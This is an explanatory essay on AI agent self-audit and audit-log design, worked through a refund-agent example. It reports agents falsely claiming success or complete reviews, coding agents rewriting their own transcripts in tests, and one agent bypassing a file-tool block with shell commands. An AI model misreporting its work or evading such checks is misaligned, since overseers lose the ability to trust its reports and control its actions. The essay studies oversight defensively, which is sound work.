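# Can an AI agent audit itself? Reading its own action log, recording the reading, and checking from outside

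## Agents, action logs and audits: the terms and an example

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a payment system, a command line or a web browser. Software around the model usually keeps an action log, a time-ordered record of what the agent did, and some agents can search it. If a manager asks such an agent whether it followed the rules, it can check the log. How far the manager can rely on the answer depends on what the log leaves out and who judges whether the actions followed the rules.

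This is a practical matter in 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that firms make claims about their agents in procurement answers and incident reports. The agents' own logs may be the only record of their actions.

### How an agent acts, and what writes it down

The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describes AI agents similarly, as systems that perceive their environment, act on it with some autonomy, and use tools when a goal requires them. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness as the software environment that surrounds the model and turns its text into action.

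Suppose a shop puts an agent in charge of refunds. The model reads a customer's complaint and writes a request in a fixed format, such as "refund ticket A, $120". The harness recognises the request, sends it to the bank and adds the bank's reply to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished.

People who test "an agent" are therefore testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. The model never receives information directly from the bank, only the replies that the harness passes back. If no reply arrives, the only information the model has is that none arrived.

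The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from beginning to result. An agent's action log meets the first definition, and it becomes an audit trail when someone keeps it so that others can check it.

The recorder is the component that writes the log entries. It may sit in the harness, out of the model's reach, or the agent may control it and so write its own log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, gives code for a recorder that attaches itself to each action and writes an entry before the action runs, after it finishes, and when it fails. In the paper's short listing, the entry written before an action holds the time, the session, the function name and the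 phase. The paper's list of goals also includes logging each call's parameters, which matters a great deal for a refund agent because nobody could check a spending limit against an entry that held only "refund issued".

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. In its example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but the action is not recoverable from it.

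### The refund agent

The shop's agent may pay at most $200 per refund, and this is its only rule. It handles three tickets in one session. The harness keeps the log, accurately recording what it sent and what came back, including the amounts. The right-hand column below comes from the bank's own ledger, which is separate from the log and which the agent never reads.

| Entry | What the agent did | Reply in the log | Bank's ledger |
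|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads ticket A | Text of the ticket | |
| 2 | Refunds A $120 | Success | $120 paid |
| 3 | Reads ticket B | Text of the ticket | |
| 4 | Refunds B $240 | Success | $240 paid |
| 5 | Reads ticket C | Text of the ticket | |
| 6 | Refunds C $80 | None; the call times out | $80 paid |
| 7 | Retries C $80 | Success | $80 paid |
| 8 | Tells its manager "three refunds, all within the limit" | | |
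| Total | | $440 refunded | $520 paid |

The $440 is the sum of the refunds that came back as successful (120 + 240 + 80). The ledger comes to $520 because the bank paid C twice. A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting for a reply. The bank had received the request in entry 6 and paid it, but no confirmation reached the harness in time. The bank then treated the retry in entry 7 as a new request.

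The session contains two faults. The refund in entry 4 breaches the rule, and anyone who reads the log can see it, since $240 is more than $200. The second fault, the double payment to C, is not in the log. A wary reader might notice the timeout and wonder what happened to the money, but the eight entries don't show it. The extra $80 can be found only by comparing the log with the ledger.

The double payment on ticket C does not break the $200 rule, since each payment was $80 and the two together make only $160. An auditor with perfect evidence but only that rule to apply would find nothing wrong. The double payment counts as a violation only if someone has also set a rule such as "pay each refund once".

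Tamper evidence is the property of a record that lets a reader detect later changes. It would not help in this example, because the log is exactly as the harness wrote it.

### Self-report, self-query, self-audit

Entry 8 is a self-report, meaning a statement by the agent about its own actions. It is wrong about the limit. Its count of three matches the number of customers but not the number of payments.

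Anthropic's guide to testing agents distinguishes the transcript of a run, which includes everything the agent wrote, its tool calls and their results, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims completion but the state of the system contradicts it. The paper found false-success rates between 13% and 89% across two benchmarks, depending on the model.

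Other self-reports can be shown to be false from the log alone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass." Its log held twelve actions that read files or ran commands, but every command was a text search through the test files, and the agent had never started the program that runs the tests. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log showed file reads, three writes and a status check, and no push. The paper's charitable reading is that such an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. A false self-report need not involve a lie, and nothing in the refund example requires one.

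It is harder to tell how common this is in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes the researchers found. Because this is a share of misalignment episodes, it doesn't measure how likely any particular report is to be wrong.

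An agent can also make a self-query, which is a request to read or search the log of its own actions, before it responds. *What is an agent harness?*, an unsigned online glossary with the same title as Google Cloud's page, offers some evidence that developers build for something like this. It says OpenAI's idea of a harness includes "observability the agent can query", meaning monitoring data that a coding agent can search. The glossary is a weak source, and the data may not include the agent's own actions.

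A self-audit is a self-query followed by the agent's judgement on whether its actions met a stated rule. Entry 8 resembles a self-audit because "all within the limit" is such a judgement, but the agent made it without a self-query. In a self-audit, the agent would at least have seen the $240 again.

### What an audit requires

The word "audit" comes from a practice with settled requirements, and a self-audit meets only some of them. In its guidance on auditing management systems, ISO (2026), the international standards body, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it, so as to determine how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. Four requirements come out of that definition:

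- a rule, which ISO calls the audit criteria
- evidence, which has to be verifiable
- a judgement that compares the evidence with the rule
- an auditor other than the party judged

When the refund agent audits itself, it can check its refunds against the rule of at most $200 per refund, provided that someone has stated that rule. The agent makes the judgement itself, and its only evidence is the log. NIST defines an *audit* as an "independent review and examination of records and activities". The log is a record, but the bank's payments are activities, and the agent has access to them only through the replies that the harness logged.

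A log may also lack the evidence needed to judge an action. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a record against a rule: the action complies, it violates the rule, or it is undecidable because the record is missing a field that the rule depends on. Under the $200 rule, the log is enough to judge every refund it shows as successful: A complies, B violates the rule, and C complies. Under the rule "pay each refund once", A and B comply as far as the log shows, but C is undecidable because entry 6 has no reply, so an auditor cannot tell whether the bank paid on that request. An honest self-audit against this second rule would have to return "cannot tell" for C, since the evidence does not support "complies".

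A self-audit has no separate auditor, whereas an organisation's internal audit is done by people who are not responsible for the work being checked. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list internal audits as first-party audits, alongside second-party audits of outside providers and third-party audits for certification or by regulators. The definition in ISO's 2015 vocabulary, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in *Audit*, has a note that assigns internal audits to "personnel not being responsible for the object audited". A firm's internal auditor may therefore check the refund desk, but a check by the clerk who paid the refunds would not count as an audit.

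The 2018 edition of the ISO guidance asked for independence "wherever practicable" and conceded that small organisations may not manage it fully, in which case they should make every effort to remove bias. The 2026 edition keeps independence among its principles. The concession for small organisations seems a poor fit for the refund agent, even if the agent is compared to a one-clerk shop that does its best. The concession covers auditors who are too close to the work, but in a self-audit the same model that chose to pay $240 decides whether $240 was acceptable. ISO also defines an auditor as a person, so applying any of this to software is an analogy. The closest term in ISO's vocabulary is probably self-declaration, a statement of conformity that an organisation makes on its own behalf. Such statements are useful, but they aren't treated as an outsider's findings.

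### Three questions about eight entries

The agent can find the breach in entry 4 by reading entries 1 to 8, although a model that saw nothing wrong with the payment when it made it might see nothing wrong on a second look. For ticket C, the agent can learn that one call timed out and another succeeded, but it can't learn from the log what happened at the bank.

Whether that reading becomes entry 9 depends on the recorder. The log already holds entries for reading tickets, so a recorder that logs every tool call would also log a search of the log. The log would then be one entry longer than the version the agent read. If the recorder leaves out such searches, the log stays the same, but a manager who later wants to know whether the agent checked before it reported cannot find out. The example stipulates that the agent made no self-query before entry 8, but if the recorder skips self-queries,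 the eight entries would be the same even if it had made one.

Last, someone outside the agent must compare its log with a record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes this a general condition for testing a log's coverage, meaning the share of relevant actions that appear in it at all. In its example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, but comparing two records reveals a gap: the mail gateway has logged a delivery, and the log of the firm's authorisation server holds no matching approval. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* suggests how much independent checks may matter. On one of its benchmarks, the false success rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% in settings without one. Those settings may differ in other respects, so the independent check may not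 account for the whole difference.

The obvious outside record for the refund agent is the bank's ledger, which would show what happened to C's money. But the ledger would show ticket B's $240 as an ordinary payment, and only someone who also knows the shop's $200 rule could tell that it was a breach.

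## How an agent's log is written and protected

The refund example is built on the assumption that the harness accurately recorded what it sent and what came back, but a real log may not be accurate. The software that writes the log and the place it keeps the file determine which actions can go missing and who could change an entry afterwards. In the shop, four components could write the log. From nearest to the model to farthest, they are the agent itself, the harness, a gateway between the agent and the bank, and a recorder inside protected hardware.

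### The agent and its harness as recorders

An agent that writes its own record can include things no other software sees, such as its reason for a payment. It can also leave things out, and any mistaken belief it holds goes into the record. If the shop kept only the agent's closing message, the whole record of the session would be entry 8, "three refunds, all within the limit". The amounts and the timeout would be missing, and if the agent later changed the message, nobody would have an original to compare it with. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without detection, and puts an agent's own narrative at 0.

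*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that distinguishes "self-recording", where the agent writes its own log, from "independent recording", where a separate component writes it. An agent whose identity no outside authority has confirmed may write its own log, but the log's opening record should declare this. Once an authority has confirmed the agent's identity, a separate component should write the entries and sign them with its own key. The proposal is a single author's Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not itself a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

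Sharif's reason is that a self-recording agent could omit or change entries without anyone outside noticing, which seems right. Sharif also claims that an independent component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is harder to accept, because the component will often belong to the firm whose agent it monitors. If the $240 refund embarrasses the shop, for example, the shop has an incentive to omit or alter the record of it.

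The harness is one step further out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in OpenClaw and similar agents, which run on a user's own machine. At each step, the harness gives the model a growing list of messages that begins with the standing instructions and the user's request. The list usually holds everything that passed between the model and its tools, including intermediate reasoning that the user may never see. If the harness saves this list to disk, it has a transcript that is fuller than anything a recorder further out could produce.

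A transcript still ends at the tool's reply, so it would not include the bank's first payment to C. Similarly, when a coding agent starts a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but the script may have changed a hundred files without printing anything.

Some AI agents can alter their own transcripts. On an ordinary computer, the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, writes the audit trail where the programs under audit cannot reach it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 mechanisms of this kind and found no equivalent in AI agents for 65 of them. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that developers run from the command line, keep their transcripts in files that the agents' own tools can modify. In tests under the loosest of three permission modes, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts.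 Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter on certain commands stopped it, and the file itself had no protection. The researchers were testing whether a barrier existed, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

The harness also loads the transcript when a user reopens an old session. In the same tests, each of the three programs loaded a forged record into the resumed session as though the user had written it, in all eight of its runs. An altered transcript can therefore mislead the agent as well as the auditor. If someone changed the shop's $240 to $200, the agent would resume with the wrong figure.

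Ghanem and Al-Bander put a provider's log at grade 1 because, they argue, logging takes away the agent's discretion over its own record. An agent that can edit its transcript keeps that discretion, so such a transcript probably belongs at grade 0, along with entry 8. Li and colleagues conclude that agents need a log of every tool call that is kept outside the agent and is append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

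### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that tool calls pass through on their way to a service such as the bank. Its main job is usually to check permission. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that permission should be checked at the moment of the tool call, because a broad credential granted at the start does little to show whether a particular request should be allowed. They also say that a full description of a call covers on whose authority the agent acts, the operation, its target, the arguments, the limits of the delegated authority, the context, and evidence of what prompted the request.

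For entry 4, those items would include the $240 amount, the $200 limit and the text of ticket B. The shop's log has the amount but not the limit. If the shop raised its limit to $250 next month, an auditor who read the log a year later might wrongly conclude that the payment was within the limit. A gateway that had to look up the limit anyway could write it into the entry.

A gateway can also write its entry before the action happens. Sharif points out that a record written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft would require a record before any action that moves money and expects a second one for the result. The shop's refund agent may well fall outside that class, but ticket C shows why the practice is useful. A recorder that wrote entries only for successful calls would have skipped entry 6, and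 the log would show a single $80 refund to C. With a record written in advance, an auditor at least knows that a request was on its way to the bank.

Checking and recording every call apparently takes little time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway that examines each call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. At the median delay, the refund agent's seven tool calls would add about 0.06 seconds to the whole session, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. In the same evaluation, Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

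The researchers measured a tool from their own group, and they say independent replication would strengthen the case. The paper attributes the 8.3 milliseconds to checking and tamper-evident recording together, but its list of what the time includes does not mention signing the record. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the delay would still be small next to the model's response time.

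The more serious weakness is that a gateway can record only the calls that pass through it. Li and colleagues found this problem with access checks. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the agent's assigned folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent used a shell command to write the file outside that folder. In four of those runs, the file tool had already blocked the write. A recorder attached only to the file tool would have logged the blocked attempts in those four runs but none of the actual writes.

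Sharif claims that an agent "cannot suppress or alter its own audit trail" once an independent component writes it. This holds only for actions that the component can detect. If the machine running the refund agent also held a password for the bank's website, the agent could pay a customer without the gateway receiving any request. The shop can close that route by giving the bank credential only to the gateway.

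An agent with no access to the gateway's machine cannot edit the gateway's log, but the shop and whoever hosts the gateway can. A recorder in attested hardware is meant to stop them from editing the log too. It runs in a sealed part of the processor, and an outsider can confirm which program is running there. It can record only what a gateway in the same position could.

### Coverage and fidelity

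Coverage doesn't measure how much each entry contains, so Nian and colleagues use two metrics. Their action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any recoverable detail in the record. For each of those recorded actions, they then calculate what share of the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct it are in the record. Record fidelity is the average of these shares.

The refund agent made four refund calls, in entries 2, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose an auditor needs the ticket, the amount and the bank's reply for each call. Entry 6 lacks the reply because it never came, and the other three entries are complete. The table compares the shop's log with two worse ones.

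| Log | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The eight entries as they stand | 4/4 = 100% | 11/12 = 92% |
| Each refund entry reads only "refund issued" | 4/4 = 100% | 0% |
| Entry 4 is missing | 3/4 = 75% | 8/9 = 89% |

By these measures, the double payment on ticket C is a gap in fidelity. The log has both calls but is missing the reply to the earlier one. No recorder on the shop's side could have recorded that reply at the time.

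The number of relevant actions has to come from outside the log, in this case from the bank's four payments. An auditor who counted log entries instead would always get 100% coverage, even for the log missing entry 4.

Retries are a weak spot in existing logs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log records only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or worked around a block. The shop's log is better because it labels entry 7 as a retry. Without that label, entries 6 and 7 could look like two separate refunds owed to customer C.

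Some log designs give up fidelity on purpose. To protect personal data, Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores a fingerprint of each tool call's parameters instead. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a piece of data, and nobody can run the computation backwards to recover the data. An auditor could not read "$240" in such a log. They would have to get the figure from somewhere else, compute its fingerprint and see whether the two codes match. The draft lets firms keep the raw data in a separate system with restricted access, and the shop's $200 rule would be hard to check without one. (An auditor who knew the exact format could try every plausible amount until one matched. But so could anyone else with the log, which rather defeats the purpose.)

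An entry can also be accurate but cover only part of its subject. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements that Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, made on the company's own systems. A program visited 3,413 public web addresses and took a fingerprint of the content at each, reading no more than 8 mebibytes (8,388,608 bytes) per address. For 74 addresses it returned exactly that many bytes, which suggests that the content continued past the limit. Another eight exceeded the limit after decompression, and Hillier had to exclude all 82.

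Each of the 82 fingerprints was correct for the bytes the program had read, but those bytes were only the first part of a page. Even if a recorder had signed a fingerprint, a witness had stored it, and protected hardware had confirmed where it came from, it would not have been evidence about the whole page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's remedy of attaching a short declaration to every important record. The declaration states whether the reading finished, which set of things the record comes from, and what the recorder left out and why. Without it, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. If the shop's recorder kept only the first page of a long complaint, entry 3 would have to disclose that, and nobody could use the entry to show what the customer had or hadn't asked for on later pages.

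### A hash chain on the refund log

A log's readers want to know whether anyone has changed it since it was written. The basic way to check is to compare fingerprints. SHA-256, the function that both Aegis and Sharif's format use, turns an input of any length into a fingerprint written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Comparing sizes instead would miss many changes. In Hillier's measurements, 298 pages changed between visits, and 294 of them had exactly as many bytes as before. Changing "$240" to "$200" in entry 4 also leaves its length the same.

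A hash chain links the fingerprints of successive entries:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The recorder computes h(1) from h(0) and entry 1, then h(2) from h(1) and entry 2, and so on up to h(8). Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it. In Sharif's version, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it. This has much the same effect, except that no later fingerprint covers the last record.

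Suppose someone changes $240 to $200 in entry 4 and leaves the rest of the file alone. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start will find that h(1), h(2) and h(3) match the stored values and h(4) does not. If the forger also replaces h(4), the mismatch moves to h(5), because the recorder computed h(5) from the old h(4). To hide the edit, the forger must replace all five fingerprints from h(4) to h(8).

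Computing the hashes takes a fraction of a second. The function H is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can reseal it. The same person could delete entry 4, recompute the chain over the remaining seven entries, and hand over a log whose chain is intact. The forged log would also make the agent's report look right, because it would contain three refund calls, for $120, $80 and $80, all within the limit.

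Cutting entries off the end is easier still. If someone removes entries 7 and 8, the first six form a valid chain without any changes. To reveal such cuts, Sharif's format uses a closing record, which contains a fingerprint computed from all the other records and should also state the number of entries. A session without one counts as "orphaned". But a forger who can rewrite the file can also write a new closing record, which is presumably why the draft recommends keeping a copy of the closing fingerprint in a separate system that accepts only additions.

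Some deletions are legitimate. EU data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, but removing an entry would break the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original's number, time and fingerprint, so the next entry still matches the stored fingerprint. The tombstone drops the content and adds the date of the deletion and the reason for it. The shop could misuse a tombstone to delete the record of the $240, but any reader would see that an entry had been there and when the shop removed it.

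### Signatures, witnesses and attested hardware

Resealing a bare chain requires no secret, but a digital signature adds one. The recorder signs each entry with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. A database administrator who deleted entry 4 could not reseal the chain without that key, because entry 5 would need a new fingerprint and therefore a new signature. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of a four-level scale of protection, above hash chains, append-only logs and logs with no protection. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any form of tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record.

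But if the shop runs the recorder, it probably also holds the signing key, and could then sign the seven-entry version as easily as the original. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require more than a signature. On their scale, a log reaches grade 2 only if an outsider has also stored its fingerprints, so a log at the top of the other scale might get no higher than grade 1.

Suppose the shop sends h(8) to an outside witness as soon as the session ends. The witness learns nothing about the refunds, since it receives only a 64-character code. If the shop later deletes entry 4 and reseals the log, the new final fingerprint will differ from the witness's copy, which the shop cannot change. The witness can't prevent the deletion or restore the entry, and the deletion will go unnoticed unless someone compares the two fingerprints.

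Checking a log against h(8) requires the whole log, which is awkward if the log is long or contains other people's data. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a better method from Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the certificates that identify websites. The recorder takes a fingerprint of each of the eight entries, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs, reducing them to four, then two, then one. The witness stores this final fingerprint, called the root.

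To prove that entry 4 belongs to the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry and three fingerprints: the one for entry 3, the joint one for entries 1 and 2, and the joint one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the witness's root. This is called an inclusion proof. It reveals nothing readable about the other tickets and stays short as the log grows. A proof for a log of a million entries would need only about 20 fingerprints.

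A consistency proof shows that a longer log contains an earlier version unchanged. Suppose the witness stored one root after entry 4 and another after entry 8. The earlier root is the joint fingerprint for entries 1 to 4, so the shop has to supply only the joint fingerprint for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines the two and compares the result with the later root. If the shop had removed entry 4 before the later root was stored, it could find no value that made the result match. The shop would also struggle to show different logs to its accountant and a regulator, because both can check what they receive against the same roots.

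This protection begins only when the root reaches the witness. An operator that sends one root every midnight can rewrite the day's entries until then. It could also invent a session, and the witness would store that log's root like any other. An outside time-stamping service, which Sharif's format also supports, proves that a record existed by a certain time. That makes backdating harder but doesn't prevent same-day fabrication.

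Hardware attestation is aimed at this earlier period. The software that produces and signs the entries runs in an enclave, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's design this includes the agent's own code. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and its settings and puts it in a signed report. An auditor then checks that:

- the fingerprint in the report matches the published one for the approved program
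- the key that signs the log entries is tied to that report, so only the approved program could have used it
- each important entry has a valid signature and an inclusion proof, and the roots are consistent with one another

An entry that passes every check gets grade 3, and one that lacks only the attestation gets grade 2. The table is based on Ghanem and Al-Bander's account of which changes each kind of record would reveal.

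| Change to the record | Agent's own summary | Provider's log | Signed and witnessed log | Log from attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits it | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The operator, host or provider rewrites it later | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider invents entries before the witness stores the root | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
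| An attacker breaks the hardware's protection | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |

The "detectable" in the top row for a provider's log assumes that the agent's tools can't reach the file, but the tools of the three command-line agents could. In the bottom row, the auditor no longer has to trust the shop, but does have to trust the maker of the chip and assume that the witness is honest.

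An audit gets the grade of the weakest record that its conclusion depends on. If seven of the shop's entries came from attested hardware and the auditor took the eighth from the agent's own summary, the evidence as a whole would be graded 0. Protecting everything to the highest grade, though, means keeping more records for longer, and some will contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the records that a conclusion will depend on. But the shop would have to know in advance which records those are, and on the day of the session nobody had a reason to single out entry 6.

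### False entries and missing entries

A log can pass all of these checks and still contain a false entry. Suppose the harness misread the bank's reply and logged the refund to A as a success when the bank had refused it. The recorder would still chain and sign the entry, the witness would store the root, and the hardware's report would confirm that the approved program had written the entry. The checks would all succeed because they compare the log with earlier versions of itself or check the identity of whatever wrote it, but don't confirm the refund with the bank.

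The checks also can't establish that every action has an entry. If the agent paid a fourth customer by a route that bypasses the gateway, the log would still have eight entries, and they would form a valid chain. Sharif's format forbids gaps and requires a special entry after a crash that stopped the recorder from writing. This works for a failure that is discovered when the agent resumes, but not for a payment that never reached the recorder, because that payment leaves no gap in the log.

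Nian and colleagues face the same difficulty with the stages of a run, such as approvals and retries. When a stage is missing from the record, their metric does not distinguish between a stage that never happened and one that nobody recorded. They suggest that recorders may need to write explicit markers when each stage begins and ends, and they consider the problem open. Markers might help with a stage that the recorder could have captured, but not with the fourth customer's payment, which would bypass the log, including any markers, and appear only in a record that someone else keeps, such as the bank's.

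## What an agent can and cannot find by reading its own log

The refund agent can draw a wrong conclusion even from a log that is accurate and that nobody has altered. Suppose it checks the log before it writes entry 8. The check has five steps:

1. choose a question to put to the log
2. retrieve the entries that bear on it
3. read those entries in context
4. judge them against the rule
5. report the result to the manager

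The first three steps make up the self-query, and the fourth turns it into a self-audit. Each step can use only what the earlier steps supplied, so if the search misses entry 4, even the most careful judgement will not recover it.

### Choosing the question and retrieving the entries

The agent first has to decide to read its log. Much of the session may already be in the model's context, the text it can read as it writes its next message, so it may answer without searching the log. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models know when a task needs an outside tool, a related ability the paper calls self-awareness. In one setting, a model named the tools a task would need without doing it. In the other, it did the task and could use tools as it liked. On the 398 tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 correctly said so 94% of the time but avoided using tools only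 59% of the time.

The benchmark shows that a model can correctly describe what a task requires and then do something else. Despite its name, none of its 1,076 tasks tests whether an agent can check its own log. It also doesn't show whether an agent would treat a question about its own past as needing a lookup.

Once the agent decides to look, its question limits what it can find. If it asks whether every refund went through, it will find the timeout in entry 6 and the successful retry in entry 7, but not the $240. It would find entry 4 by asking whether any refund exceeded $200, though that question wouldn't lead it to the timeout. It has no reason to check for a double payment unless it suspects one.

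A fixed checklist makes the result depend less on what the agent suspects. *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, includes one for auditing a customer-service agent's own transcript. Its items include statements that a tool result contradicts, actions the agent claimed but never performed, forbidden actions it attempted, and repeated identical calls. On the refund log, the last item would flag entries 6 and 7, even if the agent had never thought about double payments. But another of the paper's prompts, for self-review, also gives the model an answer key and its run's score, neither of which a refund agent has at work.

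Retrieval can fail without any sign. If the search tool returns only the latest three entries, the agent sees entries 5 to 7 and misses the $240. A search for the word "error" would miss entry 6, because there was no reply text to match. The agent could read all seven entries, but a coding agent's log may contain thousands.

Agents often don't read everything they are asked to review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of documents or code, each set small enough to fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and it read every line in only 19.3%. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

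These jobs were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. The jobs also involved files rather than logs, but an agent that skips files in a review it was asked to do could plausibly skip entries in its own log.

Another option is to shorten the log before checking it. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model turn each run into a condensed record of actions and outcomes, and another model check rules against that record alone. They scored the checks by AUC, the probability that a checker rates a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On rules that combined several facts, checks using the condensed records scored 0.777, against 0.713 for a 31-billion-parameter model that read the full run. Checking eight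 rules this way took about a fifth as much text processing, including the processing needed to write the records.

However, the condensed records could omit evidence in messages and long tool outputs. For the refund agent, that might be a line in ticket B's complaint that explains the $240.

### Reading and judging

Entry 7 looks like an ordinary $80 refund on its own. It becomes suspicious only when read with entry 6, and only if the agent interprets the timeout correctly. The agent could easily misread the timeout to mean that the first attempt failed and the second succeeded.

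The agent's own closing message can also mislead whoever reads the log. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five models read transcripts of customer-service agents and judged whether each agent had completed its task. Across five kinds of prompt, no model had an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models gave transcripts with confident completion language "completed" scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, whether or not the agent had completed the task. If the refund agent audits itself after sending entry 8, the last thing it reads will be its own claim, "all within the limit".

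One of the five prompts left out the closing message and still scored no higher than 0.65, so omitting it is not an easy remedy. The judges did, however, have a harder task than the refund agent, because they had to work out whether a customer's whole request had been met, which is much harder than comparing $240 with $200.

A model may not be the best tool for that comparison. Nagarajan and colleagues found that extracting facts by fixed rules worked better on some policies about a single action, and the $200 limit is that kind of policy. Unlike a line of code that compares each amount with 200, a model could decide that ticket B was a special case. It might reason that $40 of the refund was for postage, or that an angry customer deserved some goodwill, and approve the payment although the rule has no such exceptions. Models may also favour their own outputs, which would make a lenient judgement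 more likely.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models corrected errors more often when they were presented as coming from outside than when they were in the model's own output. On two sets of maths problems, the outside errors also prompted 179.5% and 73.6% more "correction markers", words that signal a second thought. Adding such a marker to the model's text shrank the gap in correction rates by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the ability to correct their own errors but didn't use it.

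This suggests that how the harness presents the log could affect a self-audit. If the harness returns the log as a search result, the model may treat the entries more like someone else's work than its own. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not use action logs.

Other studies disagree about how far self-correction goes:

- *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found substantial gains both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources.
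- *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model recovered from some of them, but all except R1 became noticeably less accurate.
- *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a growing literature in which self-correction has clear limits without outside feedback. It cites one study in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors ran deeper.

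Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of error. Rereading the log can reveal a mistake if the evidence is in the log, as it is for the $240, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as what the bank did with the first request for C.

### Reporting the result

An agent can reach the right finding and still send the wrong report. *MCAIR* (2026) defines one form of this, "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness", as a report that claims the agent completed the task as required when the run doesn't show that it did. Both judgements are yes-or-no. An agent that fails and says so counts as faithful. Every customer in entry 8 did get a refund, so whether the entry is unfaithful by this definition depends on whether the $200 limit is part of the task or a separate rule.

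In one such false report, described in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database showed no refund. Longer reasoning did not prevent the problem. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, falsely reported success in 79% of its failures on the customer-service benchmark, the highest rate of any model tested. The paper describes the model's reasoning as rationalising completion rather than checking it.

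The file-review study tests reporting more directly, because the agents' context contained the evidence of what they had read. The prompts asked the agents to report how they scoped the review. In 52.8% of the runs that left files unread, the agent ended by explicitly claiming a complete review, and in another 27.5% it ended without mentioning the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

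The researchers did not ask the agents to search their transcripts before reporting, so the figures describe self-reports made without a required check. An agent that had to check first might do better, but having the evidence in context was not enough to make the reports accurate.

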